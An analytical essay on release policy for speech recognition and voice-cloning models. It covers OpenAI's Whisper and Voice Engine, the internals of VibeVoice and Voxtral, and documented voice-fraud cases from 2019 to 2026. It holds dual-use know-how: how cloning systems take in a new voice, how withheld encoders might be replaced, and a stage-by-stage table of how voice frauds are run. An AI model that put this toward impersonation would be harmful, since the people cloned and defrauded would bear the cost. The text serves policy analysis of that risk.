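# Should release decisions differ by modality? Speech recognition and voice synthesis

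## Speech models and the ways of releasing them

Speech recognition turns recorded speech into text, and speech synthesis turns text into spoken audio. Voice cloning is synthesis that imitates a particular person from a sample of their voice. Developers who build all three often let anyone download the recognition model, but offer the cloning model only through their own servers or show it to nobody outside the company. OpenAI did roughly this with two models from 2022 and has published its reasons for both decisions.

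### Whisper and Voice Engine

On 21 September 2022 OpenAI published Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. It released the code for running the model together with the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download the weights, which makes Whisper an open-weights model. OpenAI explained the release briefly in *Introducing Whisper* (2022), saying that developers could build useful applications on the model and researchers could use it to study speech processing. The announcement did not discuss misuse.

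It did so in the model card, an information sheet that accompanies the weights. The card for a later version, *whisper-large-v3*, is on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In it, OpenAI concedes that cheap and accurate transcription could help more people build surveillance tools or expand existing surveillance. It adds that the models may be able to recognise specific individuals without any modification, and that nobody can restrict a released model to its intended uses. OpenAI's main argument for publishing anyway is that it expects the cost of transcription is not what limits surveillance projects, but it gives no evidence for this forecast.

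OpenAI developed the first version of Voice Engine in late 2022. The model takes a text and a 15-second recording of somebody's voice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company trained it on recordings paired with transcripts, so that it could predict the sounds a given speaker would make for a given text. The model generates speech through a diffusion process, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until the result is close to how the person in the recording would have read the text aloud. It can imitate a new speaker without retraining, so whoever supplies the recording chooses the voice.

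In September 2023 OpenAI used Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model, for the voice feature in ChatGPT. That November it added the model to its API, which lets outside software send requests to the company's servers. API customers could choose from six preset voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor. Paying customers were therefore already running the cloning model, although they could not change the sample. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that so little audio was enough. In *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, he compared the method to writing a prompt for a language model, since the sample steers a general system at the moment of use.

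OpenAI began privately testing custom voices with a few partners late in 2023 and announced the preview on 29 March 2024. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about ten developers had access. OpenAI had planned to admit as many as 100 but cut the number after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI said it was being cautious because the voices could be misused, and it considered the risks especially pressing in an election year. Among other measures, it urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity and called for the public to learn how deceptive generated audio can be.

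Under their contracts, the partners had to obtain explicit and informed consent from the original speaker, tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and not build features that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI put a watermark (a hidden signal that identifies the source) in the audio and monitored how partners used the model. For any wider release, it also wanted a check that the speaker was knowingly adding their voice and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy.

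OpenAI's explanations for Whisper and Voice Engine do not quite match. For Whisper, it asked how much the release would add to surveillance that was already possible. It did not ask the equivalent question about Voice Engine in either of its 2024 posts, although voice cloning was already on sale elsewhere. Willison mentions that he had experimented with ElevenLabs, a rival service, and knew that a short snippet of audio could produce a good clone. OpenAI may well have had an answer, but it published its conclusion without one.

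### What OpenAI offers in late 2026

The contrast between open recognition and closed cloning has since blurred, starting with recognition. In March 2025 OpenAI launched gpt-4o-transcribe and a smaller version, both of which made fewer transcription errors than Whisper, but it did not release the weights of either. In a TechCrunch report reprinted by Business Ghana, Jeff Harris, a member of OpenAI's product staff, said the new models were "much bigger than Whisper", would not run on a laptop as Whisper does, and so were poor candidates for an open release. His explanation concerned hardware and did not suggest that transcription had become more dangerous. OpenAI also sells access to these models, which gives it a commercial reason to keep the weights, though Harris did not cite it. A developer's decision to keep a model closed is therefore weak evidence that it considers the model hazardous.

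The synthesis model that OpenAI launched the same day came with preset voices only. OpenAI said in *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025) that it monitored the voices to make sure they matched the presets, and that it was exploring ways for developers to bring their own. By December 2025 it was advertising broader access to what it now called Custom Voices. Salama (2025) wrote in *Updates for developers building with voice* that, "to ensure safe use", the company still offered them only to eligible customers, who had to contact its sales staff.

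That remains the position for cloning in late 2026, but there is now a second way to get a custom voice. According to its changelog, OpenAI opened "prompt-to-voice" to every API customer on 16 October 2026. The customer describes a voice, such as a calm adult with an American accent, and the system generates it. OpenAI's developer guide sets out the terms for both methods. An organisation can create up to 100 voices from descriptions, but cannot request a child's voice or an imitation of a named person or fictional character. Voices from recordings require approval, and an organisation can have at most 20. The speaker must record a fixed sentence of consent, and the system rejects any voice sample from a different speaker.

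OpenAI offers both speech recognition and voice synthesis to ordinary customers on its servers, and it does not release the weights of its newer models for either. It may once have drawn its line between recognition and synthesis, but it now restricts copying a real person's voice.

### Five capabilities

Arguments about "speech AI" often conflate several capabilities that should be named separately. Speech recognition, or transcription, turns speech into text, such as video captions or meeting notes. Synthesis with a preset voice turns text into speech, using a voice that the developer has fixed and the user can only select. A website might use it to read its blog posts aloud.

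Voice cloning uses a sample supplied by the user instead of a preset voice. HeyGen, a video company among OpenAI's first partners, used Voice Engine to translate a speaker's videos into other languages in that speaker's own voice. In its account of the preview, OpenAI also reports that doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute restored the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. This required a sample of the patient's own speech, which came from a video for a school project.

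Speaker identification means working out whose voice is in a recording. A smart speaker in a shared home does this to open the right person's calendar. Some banks use a related check on the telephone, which compares a caller's voice with that of the person they claim to be. Diarization marks which speaker said what, without necessarily naming anyone, as in a transcript with the labels "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2".

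These boundaries are not firm. According to the Whisper model card, the models may be able to do speaker classification or diarization after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), though nobody had robustly evaluated them for these tasks. Diarization also becomes identification if someone matches a label such as "Speaker 2" to a known voice.

### From internal use to open weights

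*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the range between closed and open release into six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. Gating, which means admitting only selected users, is a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting or with downloads. A partner preview like the one for Voice Engine combines gating with hosting, since the model stays on the developer's machines. OpenAI's speech models have spanned most of the range.

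| Way of releasing | What outsiders get | Control that stays with the developer | Example from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, or a demonstration | All of it | The Voice Engine prototype of late 2022 |
| Partner preview | A few chosen organisations use the model under contract | Choosing partners, setting terms, monitoring use, ending access | Cloning with Voice Engine, March 2024 |
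| Hosted access | Account holders send requests through a website or API | Checking, logging, limiting and refusing requests; blocking users | Preset voices; gpt-4o-transcribe |
| Open weights | The trained model as a file | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce | Whisper |

The large drop in control comes between the last two rows. With hosted access, every request passes through the developer's servers. If a customer starts producing fake calls from a relative in distress, the developer can in principle notice and close the account. Once the weights are on someone else's computer, the developer cannot see how they are used, and Solaiman adds that users can more easily weaken or switch off safety controls such as content filters. Removing the file from a platform later reduces its reach but does not recall copies already downloaded. Gating the download helps only a little, because people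 who have the file can pass it on.

In a staged release, a developer can study each step before taking the next. OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model, in four sizes over nine months in 2019. The method fails if the weights leak early. In 2022, Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

Solaiman calls a system fully open only if every component is public, including the training data as well as the weights. Whisper does not meet that standard. The European Open Source AI Index records, for a 2024 version, that OpenAI has released the code for running the model but not the code for training it, and has not fully documented the data. These gaps hinder researchers who want to reproduce Whisper, but not people who want to use it to transcribe intercepted calls.

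Hosted access is also less safe than the table might suggest. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that thieves can steal customers' API keys, and that a hosted model can lose its safeguards if the developer lets customers fine-tune it. Monitoring also reduces honest users' privacy, because the company that watches for abuse receives their recordings, so a doctor dictating patient notes has good reason to prefer a model that runs in the surgery.

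They argue more broadly that releasing a model does not settle who can use it. They distinguish availability from access, which depends on resources such as computing hardware, on technical usability, and on whether the model is useful to the person. Whisper is accessible in all three respects. Its smallest version has 39 million parameters (individual weights) and its largest about 1.5 billion, small enough to run on ordinary computers. A very large transcription model with open weights would reach far fewer people, and Harris's remark about laptops is essentially about access. The same reasoning applies to harm. An unskilled fraudster can easily use a cloning tool that has a simple interface and needs only a 15-second sample, whereas using the weights alone takes some technical knowledge, at least until somebody builds an interface.

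Solaiman and colleagues also consider modality, the kind of data that a model takes in or puts out, such as text, audio or images. They argue that some modalities lend themselves more to misuse and have had less research on safeguards. Their example is voice cloning, which helps both scammers and patients who have lost their voices to disease. Many cloning platforms forbid copying people without consent, but most do not ask for proof of it. The example is a good one, but it illustrates a problem with voice cloning rather than with audio as a whole. Transcribing speech and reading a blog post aloud in a preset voice also involve audio, and neither raises the consent problem in that form.

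### Where a release line can run

A technology is dual-use if people can use it for both good and harm. All five capabilities above qualify, so the label alone is not enough to decide which of them to publish. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. OpenAI's remark about the cost of transcription is a marginal-risk argument. Such arguments can become outdated, because a cloning model that would have added a great deal of risk in 2022 may add little once comparable models are free to download.

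A model family is a set of models that share parts, training data or design but do different tasks. A developer with such a family must decide what to give away, what to offer only from its own servers and what to keep to itself. It can make this division in at least three ways.

A release rule based on modality would publish models that take audio in and withhold models that produce it. This rule is easy to state and check, and it fits the popular picture of Whisper and Voice Engine. However, it would publish speaker identification, which can unmask an anonymous caller, and withhold a harmless preset voice. It also doesn't cover models that do both jobs, such as GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI brought to its API in September 2026. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains that GPT-Live-1 handles incoming and outgoing speech together in a single model.

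Release decisions can be based on what a person can do with the model, allowing transcription and preset voices while restricting cloning and speaker identification. This tracks the harm much better, and it is close to what OpenAI now does on its servers. In ChatGPT, GPT‑Live has predefined voices and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), safeguards against imitating a real person. These distinctions are harder to enforce when a developer wants to publish weights. Voice Engine used the same model for preset voices and clones, and the only difference was who supplied the sample. OpenAI could control that choice on its own servers but not in a downloaded file, so releasing the preset voices would also have released the cloning.

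Drawing the line by component means releasing some parts of a system and withholding others. Many synthesis systems contain a part that converts a voice sample into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how a person's voice sounds. A developer could publish everything except that part and include a few ready-made embeddings, so that users get preset voices but can't easily add their own. Speaker identification, a recognition task, relies on the same sort of embedding, so a developer who withholds the part from its synthesis release would also have to leave it out of its recognition release, where a line by modality would have allowed it. This approach works only if the part can be cleanly separated from the rest of the system and outsiders can't cheaply train a replacement.

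## What speech recognition and speech synthesis share

Following a recording through a recogniser, then a sentence through a cloning synthesiser, shows which parts the two share and helps show whether a developer can cleanly separate one component from the rest. VibeVoice, a family of speech models from Microsoft Research, is a convenient example because it includes both. Voxtral TTS, a synthesiser from the French company Mistral, has a different design and depends on a recogniser in a less obvious way.

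### From a recording to text

Digital audio is a long list of numbers. VibeVoice, for example, uses 24,000 for each second of sound. Most of that detail isn't needed to work out what somebody said, so a recogniser begins with an encoder, a network that compresses the audio into a shorter sequence of embeddings, which are lists of numbers summarising each moment. A decoder then turns the embeddings into words. *WhisperSpeech* (Clapa, 2023) describes Whisper this way and adds that the encoder's output still carries prosody, the rhythm and intonation of the speech, even though a plain transcript leaves it out.

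*VibeVoice-ASR Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser with two parallel encoders, an acoustic one that preserves how the recording sounds and a semantic one that preserves what the speaker said. Both produce 7.5 frames a second, so each frame summarises 3,200 audio samples, or about 133 milliseconds. A language model built from Qwen2.5, an open text model, turns the frames into a transcript with speaker labels and times. An hour of audio comes to only 27,000 frames, so the model can process a whole meeting at once and keep its labels consistent. Because the model performs transcription and diarization as a single task, Microsoft could not publish one without the other.

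In symbols, a recogniser estimates $p(\text{text} \mid \text{audio})$. The $p$ stands for probability and the bar means "given", so this is the probability of a particular text given a particular recording. The language model writes the text in small pieces, and the probability of the whole is a product:

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{audio}) = \prod_{j=1}^{N} p(y_j \mid \text{audio}, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

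Here $y_j$ is the $j$-th piece of text, $N$ is the number of pieces, and $\prod$ means the terms are multiplied. If the model gives "two" a probability of 0.9 as the first word and "tickets" 0.8 as the next, then "two tickets" gets 0.72. *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report* (Tu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of product for live transcription, but its model receives the audio in 2.9-second segments, each with the half-second that follows it.

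### From a sentence to a voice

A voice-cloning synthesiser estimates $p(\text{audio} \mid \text{text}, \text{voice})$, the probability of the audio given the words and a description of the speaker. Preset voices and clones differ only in who supplies that description.

*VibeVoice* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech synthesiser that runs a recognition component, the semantic encoder, for every frame of sound it generates. The acoustic encoder first converts the voice sample into frames. The language model takes these frames, followed by the text, and computes an internal summary of what should come next. A small network called the diffusion head uses that summary to turn random noise into the next acoustic frame in ten steps, and the acoustic decoder converts the frame into 133 milliseconds of sound. The semantic encoder then processes the new sound and passes the result back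 to the language model before the next frame, which helps the speech follow the text in long passages.

Voxtral TTS divides the work differently. *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech tokenizer, or codec, that cuts audio into 12.5 frames a second and represents each frame with 37 tokens, which are whole numbers. One token is semantic, with 8,192 possible values, and the other 36 are acoustic, with 21 each. Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) gives the sizes of the parts. A backbone of 3.4 billion parameters takes the text and a voice sample (three seconds is enough) and predicts the semantic token for each frame. An acoustic model of 390 million parameters fills in the other 36 by flow matching, a relative of diffusion that also starts from noise. The codec, with 300 million parameters, then turns the tokens into a waveform.

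The formulas for recognition and synthesis look like mirror images, so one might hope to run a recogniser backwards. Leaving the voice aside for simplicity, Bayes's rule shows what is missing:

$$p(\text{audio} \mid \text{text}) = \frac{p(\text{text} \mid \text{audio}) \; p(\text{audio})}{p(\text{text})}$$

A recogniser supplies the first factor in the numerator but not $p(\text{audio})$, the probability that a given stretch of sound would occur at all. That probability distinguishes natural speech from noise that a recogniser happens to transcribe as the right sentence. In VibeVoice, the information needed to estimate it is mostly in the components that generate sound, which the recogniser does not contain.

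### Speaker embeddings

Speaker identification needs a way to compare voices without comparing words. The usual method is to reduce each recording to a speaker embedding and to measure how closely two of these lists point in the same direction. The measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The top line multiplies corresponding entries of $a$ and $b$ and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means more similar voices.

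Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough for an example. Suppose recordings A, B and C have the embeddings (3, 4, 0), (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4), each of length 5. For A and B, multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 12 + 12 + 0 = 24. Dividing by the product of the two lengths gives a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. For A and C the sum is 0 + 12 + 0 = 12, so the similarity is 0.48. When the VibeVoice team labelled its training data, its software treated two groups of clips as one speaker if the similarity between their average embeddings was above 0.67. That rule would label A and B as the same speaker and C as a different one. The threshold suits one particular embedding network and would not carry over to another.

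Jia, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2018) showed in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* that an embedding that can tell people apart can also be used to imitate them. They began with a network for speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. The network had learned from 36 million short, untranscribed utterances by 18,000 American speakers, and it reduced each voice to an embedding of 256 numbers. They froze this network and trained a separate synthesiser to read text aloud in the voice the embedding represented. A third network turned the result into a waveform. Given about five seconds of speech from someone outside its training data, the system could produce new sentences in roughly that person's voice.

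The clones only roughly matched the voices they copied. Listeners rated similarity from 1 to 5. On the cleaner of two datasets, two genuine recordings of the same person scored 4.67, and recordings of two different people of the same gender scored 2.25. Clones of speakers absent from the training data scored 3.28, a little under halfway between. More importantly, the verification network worked for synthesis even though nobody had trained it for that purpose. Jia and colleagues also fed the synthesiser random embeddings and got plausible voices that resembled none of the training speakers, so a developer can offer preset voices that belong to no real person.

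Developers still use speaker embeddings to measure how good a clone is. Liu and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.786 between Voxtral's English clones and the original voices, compared with 0.484 for the commercial model ElevenLabs v3. They also used similarity as one criterion for choosing which outputs Voxtral should learn to prefer in a final round of training, though that round barely changed its similarity scores. Better speaker identification therefore helps developers measure their clones more accurately, even when the two systems share no components.

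### Whisper inside a synthesiser

WhisperSpeech is the clearest case of someone reusing an open recogniser for synthesis. Google had published a paper on its synthesiser, SPEAR TTS, but had not released the code or weights. Clapa's employer, the software consultancy Collabora, wanted an open equivalent. Google's system used custom models to transcribe speech and extract semantic tokens. Collabora, which was already building a live transcription tool on Whisper, tried using Whisper for both jobs.

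Clapa describes the result as Whisper in reverse, which fits the data flow but is a little misleading about the work involved. Collabora kept Whisper's encoder and rounded its output to a limited set of values, which became the semantic tokens. It then had to train two new models, one to predict semantic tokens from text and another to predict acoustic tokens from semantic ones. To produce the sound, it used two more open components: EnCodec, Meta's audio codec, and Vocos, which turns EnCodec's tokens into clearer speech. Collabora's *WhisperSpeech* reports voice cloning from a reference clip in January 2024, about sixteen months after Whisper's release. One demonstration copied Winston Churchill's voice, including the radio static in the original.

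Whisper saved Collabora a good deal of effort. For any language Whisper already handled, Collabora could extract semantic tokens from audio without human transcripts. But Google had reached a similar design without Whisper, so the open recogniser was probably not essential to the project. Whisper also did not help generate the waveform.

Voxtral's dependence on Whisper is harder to spot because no part of Whisper remains in the finished model. While training the codec, Mistral ran a frozen copy of Whisper on the same audio and penalised the codec when its semantic tokens differed from Whisper's internal state. The penalty was one minus the cosine similarity between the two, the same measure used in the example above to compare voices, applied here to content. The codec thus learned from a recogniser which parts of a sound matter to its meaning.

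Recognisers also produce training data for synthesisers. A synthesiser learns from recordings paired with text, and hardly anyone pays people to transcribe as much speech as it needs. Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris, used a medium-sized version of Whisper to transcribe 2.5 million hours of public audio for its synthesiser. Microsoft used a faster version of Whisper to transcribe podcasts for VibeVoice, and Mistral used its own recogniser. Synthesisers can in turn produce training data for recognisers, as when VibeVoice's recogniser learned partly from about 6,000 hours of speech that its synthesiser had produced.

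Withholding a recogniser's encoder would not prevent this use, because a transcription service that returns only text is enough to label data. To prevent it, a developer would have to restrict transcription itself, and Whisper is already public.

### What VibeVoice's two models have in common

Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, the project's public page, presents the low-frame-rate tokenizers as a core innovation of the whole family. The recogniser uses only their encoders.

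| Part | What it learned to do | In the recogniser? | In the synthesiser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic encoder | Compress sound so that the decoder can rebuild it | Yes | Yes, for the voice sample |
| Semantic encoder | Extract content, with transcription as the exercise | Yes | Yes, for speech generated so far |
| Language model | Process text, then one of the two tasks | Yes, in its own version | Yes, in its own version |
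| Diffusion head | Predict the next acoustic frame | No | Yes |
| Acoustic decoder | Turn frames back into a waveform | No | Yes |

The models share the two encoders. Their language models both derive from Qwen2.5, but Microsoft trained them separately, and anyone can download Qwen2.5 regardless of what Microsoft does with VibeVoice.

Peng and colleagues removed the semantic encoder, which had learned from transcription, from the synthesiser and generated podcasts with the acoustic encoder alone. The share of wrong words rose from 1.84% to 6.22% overall, but with a single speaker it fell from 1.93% to 1.06%. The single-speaker test had at most 30 samples, so the small improvement may be chance, but there is no sign that one voice reading one script needs the semantic encoder. Microsoft left it out of a later, smaller synthesiser. Most fraudulent calls involve one cloned voice, so withholding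 the semantic encoder would be a poor way to prevent them.

They also tried a single encoder for both kinds of information, and speaker similarity fell to 0.45, compared with 0.64 with two encoders. At 7.5 frames a second, one representation seems to have too little room for both the words and the fine detail of a voice. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to separate recognition from cloning, since it suggests that a recogniser built purely for transcription could discard much of what a cloner needs. VibeVoice's recogniser, however, also has to tell speakers apart, and it keeps the acoustic encoder.

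### The work that remains

Someone who downloads a recogniser and wants a synthesiser still has to train a model that generates sound. Microsoft trained the smaller VibeVoice synthesiser in about 170 hours on 64 specialised processors, or nearly 11,000 processor-hours. It started from Qwen2.5 and had already finished the tokenizers. Renting the processors at an assumed $2 or $3 an hour would cost roughly $20,000 to $35,000, excluding failed attempts, staff and data preparation. Kyutai used 32 processors for its main training run. Collabora scaled WhisperSpeech to more than 80,000 hours of speech with donated time on a German supercomputer.

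Jia and colleagues used much less transcribed speech, 44 hours in one version and 436 in another, although their verification network was trained on far more speech. Their clones were also much weaker than current ones. A start-up or a well-funded university group could meet any of these requirements, but a lone fraudster almost certainly would not try. However, only one group has to do the work and publish the result, and several have, so anyone who wants to clone a voice in 2026 can download a finished synthesiser instead of converting a recogniser.

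Releasing another transcription model of ordinary quality therefore adds little risk from conversion into a synthesiser. Distinguishing by modality is more defensible than the shared parts might suggest, because a published recogniser leaves out the half of a synthesiser that takes more resources to build. But this distinction ignores which encoders come with the recogniser, and one of them may be the part that takes in a new voice.

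### Where a new voice enters

In VibeVoice, the voice sample reaches the language model only through the acoustic encoder. In Voxtral, the sample also passes through an encoder, which is half of the model's codec. Neither model needs its encoder to generate speech in a preset voice, because the developer can run the encoder once and store its output. A developer who wants to release some components and withhold others can therefore publish the stored voices without the encoder.

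Mistral did this with its Voxtral speech synthesis model. The card for the public weights, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, lists 20 preset voices and directs customers who want others to Mistral's hosted service. Trying to clone a voice with the public files produces an error because the encoder's weights are missing, according to *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide from vLLM, which makes software for running such models. If the encoder makes up about half of the codec, it has about 150 million parameters, less than 4% of the whole model.

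Withholding the voice encoder removes less than withholding any other part. The decoder makes sound from the backbone's output, so removing either would leave the model silent. Removing the semantic encoder from VibeVoice would spoil long dialogues but leave single-voice cloning largely intact. Withholding the voice encoder also hinders retraining. In both designs it supplies the acoustic frames or tokens that the synthesiser learns to predict, so an outsider would normally need it to teach the published model a new voice.

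Withholding the encoder still protects a synthesis release only if the encoder stays secret. In the system of Jia and colleagues, an ordinary speaker verification network supplied the representation of the voice, so Google would also have had to keep that network out of any speaker identification tool it published. An unrelated verification network could not have directly replaced it, because its numbers would have represented voices differently.

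*VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B*, Jinstudio's copy of a Microsoft model card, explains that Microsoft removed the acoustic tokenizer from its small VibeVoice synthesiser so that users could not create their own voice embeddings. Yet the open VibeVoice recogniser includes an acoustic encoder of the same design. It is unclear whether the weights are identical. If they are, Microsoft withheld the encoder from the synthesiser but released it with the recogniser.

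Kyutai's arrangement is tidier because its synthesiser takes the voice from a separate embedding rather than from the codec. Kyutai could therefore publish the whole codec, including the encoder and decoder, and supply ready-made embeddings for a selection of voices. It keeps private only the means of making new embeddings. None of these designs prevents an outsider from training a replacement encoder from scratch, and the small size of the missing part suggests that this would be easier than building a synthesiser.

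### One network for listening and speaking

Everything so far assumes that the recogniser and the synthesiser are separate models, but some newer systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, take in and produce speech in a single network. One can think of such a model as learning $p(\text{text}, \text{audio})$, the probability of words and sounds occurring together. The same weights can then be used for recognition if the sound comes first, or for synthesis if the text does.

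Kyutai's models show how little recognition and synthesis can differ. Its conversational model Moshi and its synthesiser both handle text and audio as parallel streams. In the synthesiser, the audio runs 16 frames (1.28 seconds) behind the text, so the model has the words before it has to produce the sound. Kyutai also describes the reverse arrangement, in which the text lags and the model predicts words from audio it has already received. Each direction still needs training, but the architecture is the same.

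A developer that uses one network for both recognition and synthesis cannot release the recogniser separately. It could withhold the codec's decoder so that the published model returned only text, but the network would still have learned to predict speech tokens. Most of the expensive training would already be done, and an outsider would need only a matching decoder to produce speech. Removing the encoder, which suits Voxtral, would not work for a model that holds spoken conversations, because the model needs the encoder to take in the user's speech. An encoder that passes on the sound of that speech may also pass on enough of the voice to imitate.

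A developer that runs the model on its own servers can check that the output matches an approved voice, as OpenAI does. If it released the weights, it would have to train the model to keep to that voice whatever the input, and users could try to undo that by training the model further. A developer that wants to release speech recognition but withhold voice cloning would be safer training a separate recogniser whose encoder retains as little of the speaker's voice as possible, though this model may be worse at telling speakers apart.

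## How cloned voices are used for fraud

Withholding a voice encoder is worthwhile only if cloned voices make criminals much more effective. People lied about who they were on the telephone long before voice cloning existed, and much of the work in such a fraud has little to do with how the caller sounds.

### The stages of a voice fraud

| Stage | What the fraudster does | What cloning contributes |
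|---|---|---|
| Victim | Finds someone with money, and a person whom that victim would obey or want to help | Nothing, except that people with public recordings are easier to imitate |
| Voice sample | Takes a few seconds of that person's speech from a video or a voicemail greeting | An ordinary impostor can skip this stage |
| Speech | Makes a model speak in that person's voice | The victim recognises somebody they know |
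| Pretext | Invents an emergency or a secret deal that leaves no time for checking | A weak story becomes more believable |
| Payment | Gives the victim an account number and moves the money on quickly | Nothing |

Cloning matters when the victim knows the voice. Someone who pretends to be a police officer or a bank employee is usually impersonating a person the victim has never heard, so any confident voice works, whether human or a preset synthetic one. In Switzerland, people reported more than 400 fake calls from "the authorities" every month from January to June. The number fell below 100 in July, after a new rule required the identification of foreign calls that display a false Swiss number, according to Swissinfo's *Fake authority scams fall 75% in Switzerland*. One month is a short record, but the rule, which has nothing to do with AI, seems to have prevented most of these frauds.

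Fraudsters also use cloned voices to pose as relatives and friends. According to a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion, a familiar voice lowers people's defences (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*). Fraudsters can strengthen the effect with a false caller ID. In July 2025, Sharon Brightwell received a call that displayed her daughter's number and sounded like her daughter (Šlerka, 2026, *When Your Clone Calls*). In Kolkata, a 67-year-old man sent 95,990 rupees in under an hour to a caller who sounded like an acquaintance and said that a relative was in hospital (Seth, 2026, *When your voice is no longer proof*).

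Even grandparent scams can work without a cloned voice. American prosecutors have charged 25 Canadians with taking $21 million from elderly people by posing as grandchildren in trouble. AI Incident Database's *Canadian Fraud Ring Allegedly Used AI Voice Cloning* (2025) lists the use of cloning only as an allegation. A caller who sobs over a bad line may not need to sound much like the grandchild, because the grandparent imagines the resemblance.

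A fraudster who types a script for a model to read can leave a voicemail or play a short cry for help, but will struggle if the victim asks questions, because typing each reply causes a delay. Voice conversion avoids this delay by letting the fraudster talk in the cloned voice. *When voices can be cloned* defines it as changing the speaker's timbre, the characteristic colour of a voice, while keeping the words. Scammers also pressure employees to skip the usual checks by appealing to their discretion or demanding immediate payment, according to the Swiss Federal Office for Cyber Security.

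### Cases from 2019 to 2026

In an early and often repeated case from March 2019, the chief executive of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like the head of its German parent company and asked for an urgent payment to a Hungarian supplier. The company lost $243,000, which the fraudsters quickly moved to another account. Trend Micro's *Unusual CEO Fraud via Deepfake Audio Steals US$243,000 From UK Company* takes its account from the Wall Street Journal. The insurer Euler Hermes confirmed the case but declined to name either company, according to The Verge Today. The claim that software produced the voice therefore depends on what a deceived executive remembered and what an insurer concluded, and a talented mimic could perhaps have produced it instead.

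The evidence is much better for the robocall that tens of thousands of Democratic voters received in January 2024. A 40-second recording in a voice like Joe Biden's told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that Steven Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the call and that Paul Carpenter, a magician, made the audio with ElevenLabs. Carpenter made it for $150, and ElevenLabs' cloning service cost as little as $5 a month. Within a month of the call, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that existing law on automated calls covers AI voices, as OST, a Swiss university, notes in its podcast on AI and security. The commission also fined Kramer $6 million and the company that carried the calls $1 million. New Hampshire brought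 about two dozen criminal charges against Kramer. He admitted commissioning the call but said he had meant it as a warning about AI, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all the charges that went to trial.

In the same month as the robocall, the engineering firm Arup lost about $26 million in Hong Kong. A finance employee received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The South China Morning Post reports that the employee then joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside.

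Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reports that Arup later confirmed the fraudsters used "fake voices and images", but the company did not explain how. A Hong Kong police officer believed that they had downloaded videos in advance and added artificial voices. The officer also said the employee paid because the people on the call looked real. The voices alone might not have persuaded him, so the Arup case is a weaker example of voice cloning than its fame suggests. Police had made no arrests by May 2024, according to Tech Monitor.

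In two cases from 2025, impostors imitated government ministers. In February, callers imitating Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, phoned some of the country's best-known business people and asked for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million, which police traced to a Dutch account and froze. Italian officials and newspapers suspected AI, but they inferred this from how convincing the voice was. In June, someone posing as the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, contacted at least five people on the messaging service Signal, including three foreign ministers. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them, and such recordings can be examined by investigators. A State Department cable attributed the imitation to AI. The Washington Post, which obtained the cable, reported no sign that the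 attempt had worked.

The largest and best-documented case of 2026 became public on 5 November, when federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men for allegedly impersonating company executives and lawyers and stealing about $129 million. The men are in Europe awaiting extradition, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) says the alleged scheme ran from 2024 to 2026, with calls that persuaded employees to wire the money. In their announcement, the prosecutors refer to imitated "voices or images" and credit "super intelligence", but don't name any tool. The charges include wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. Until a court tests them, nobody outside the investigation can tell how much of the $129 million depended on cloned voices.

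Smaller cases from the same year are no clearer. In January, an entrepreneur in the Swiss canton of Schwyz sent several million francs to an account in Asia after two weeks of calls from an apparent business partner, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions*. So many calls suggest live conversation, which would require voice conversion or a very fast synthesiser, if software was used at all. The Swiss cyber office treats the case as an AI imitation. In October, Cole (2026) reported in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* that scammers had copied the voice of a particular American sheriff. Some local people know their sheriff's voice, so a clone can make even a fake call from the authorities more convincing.

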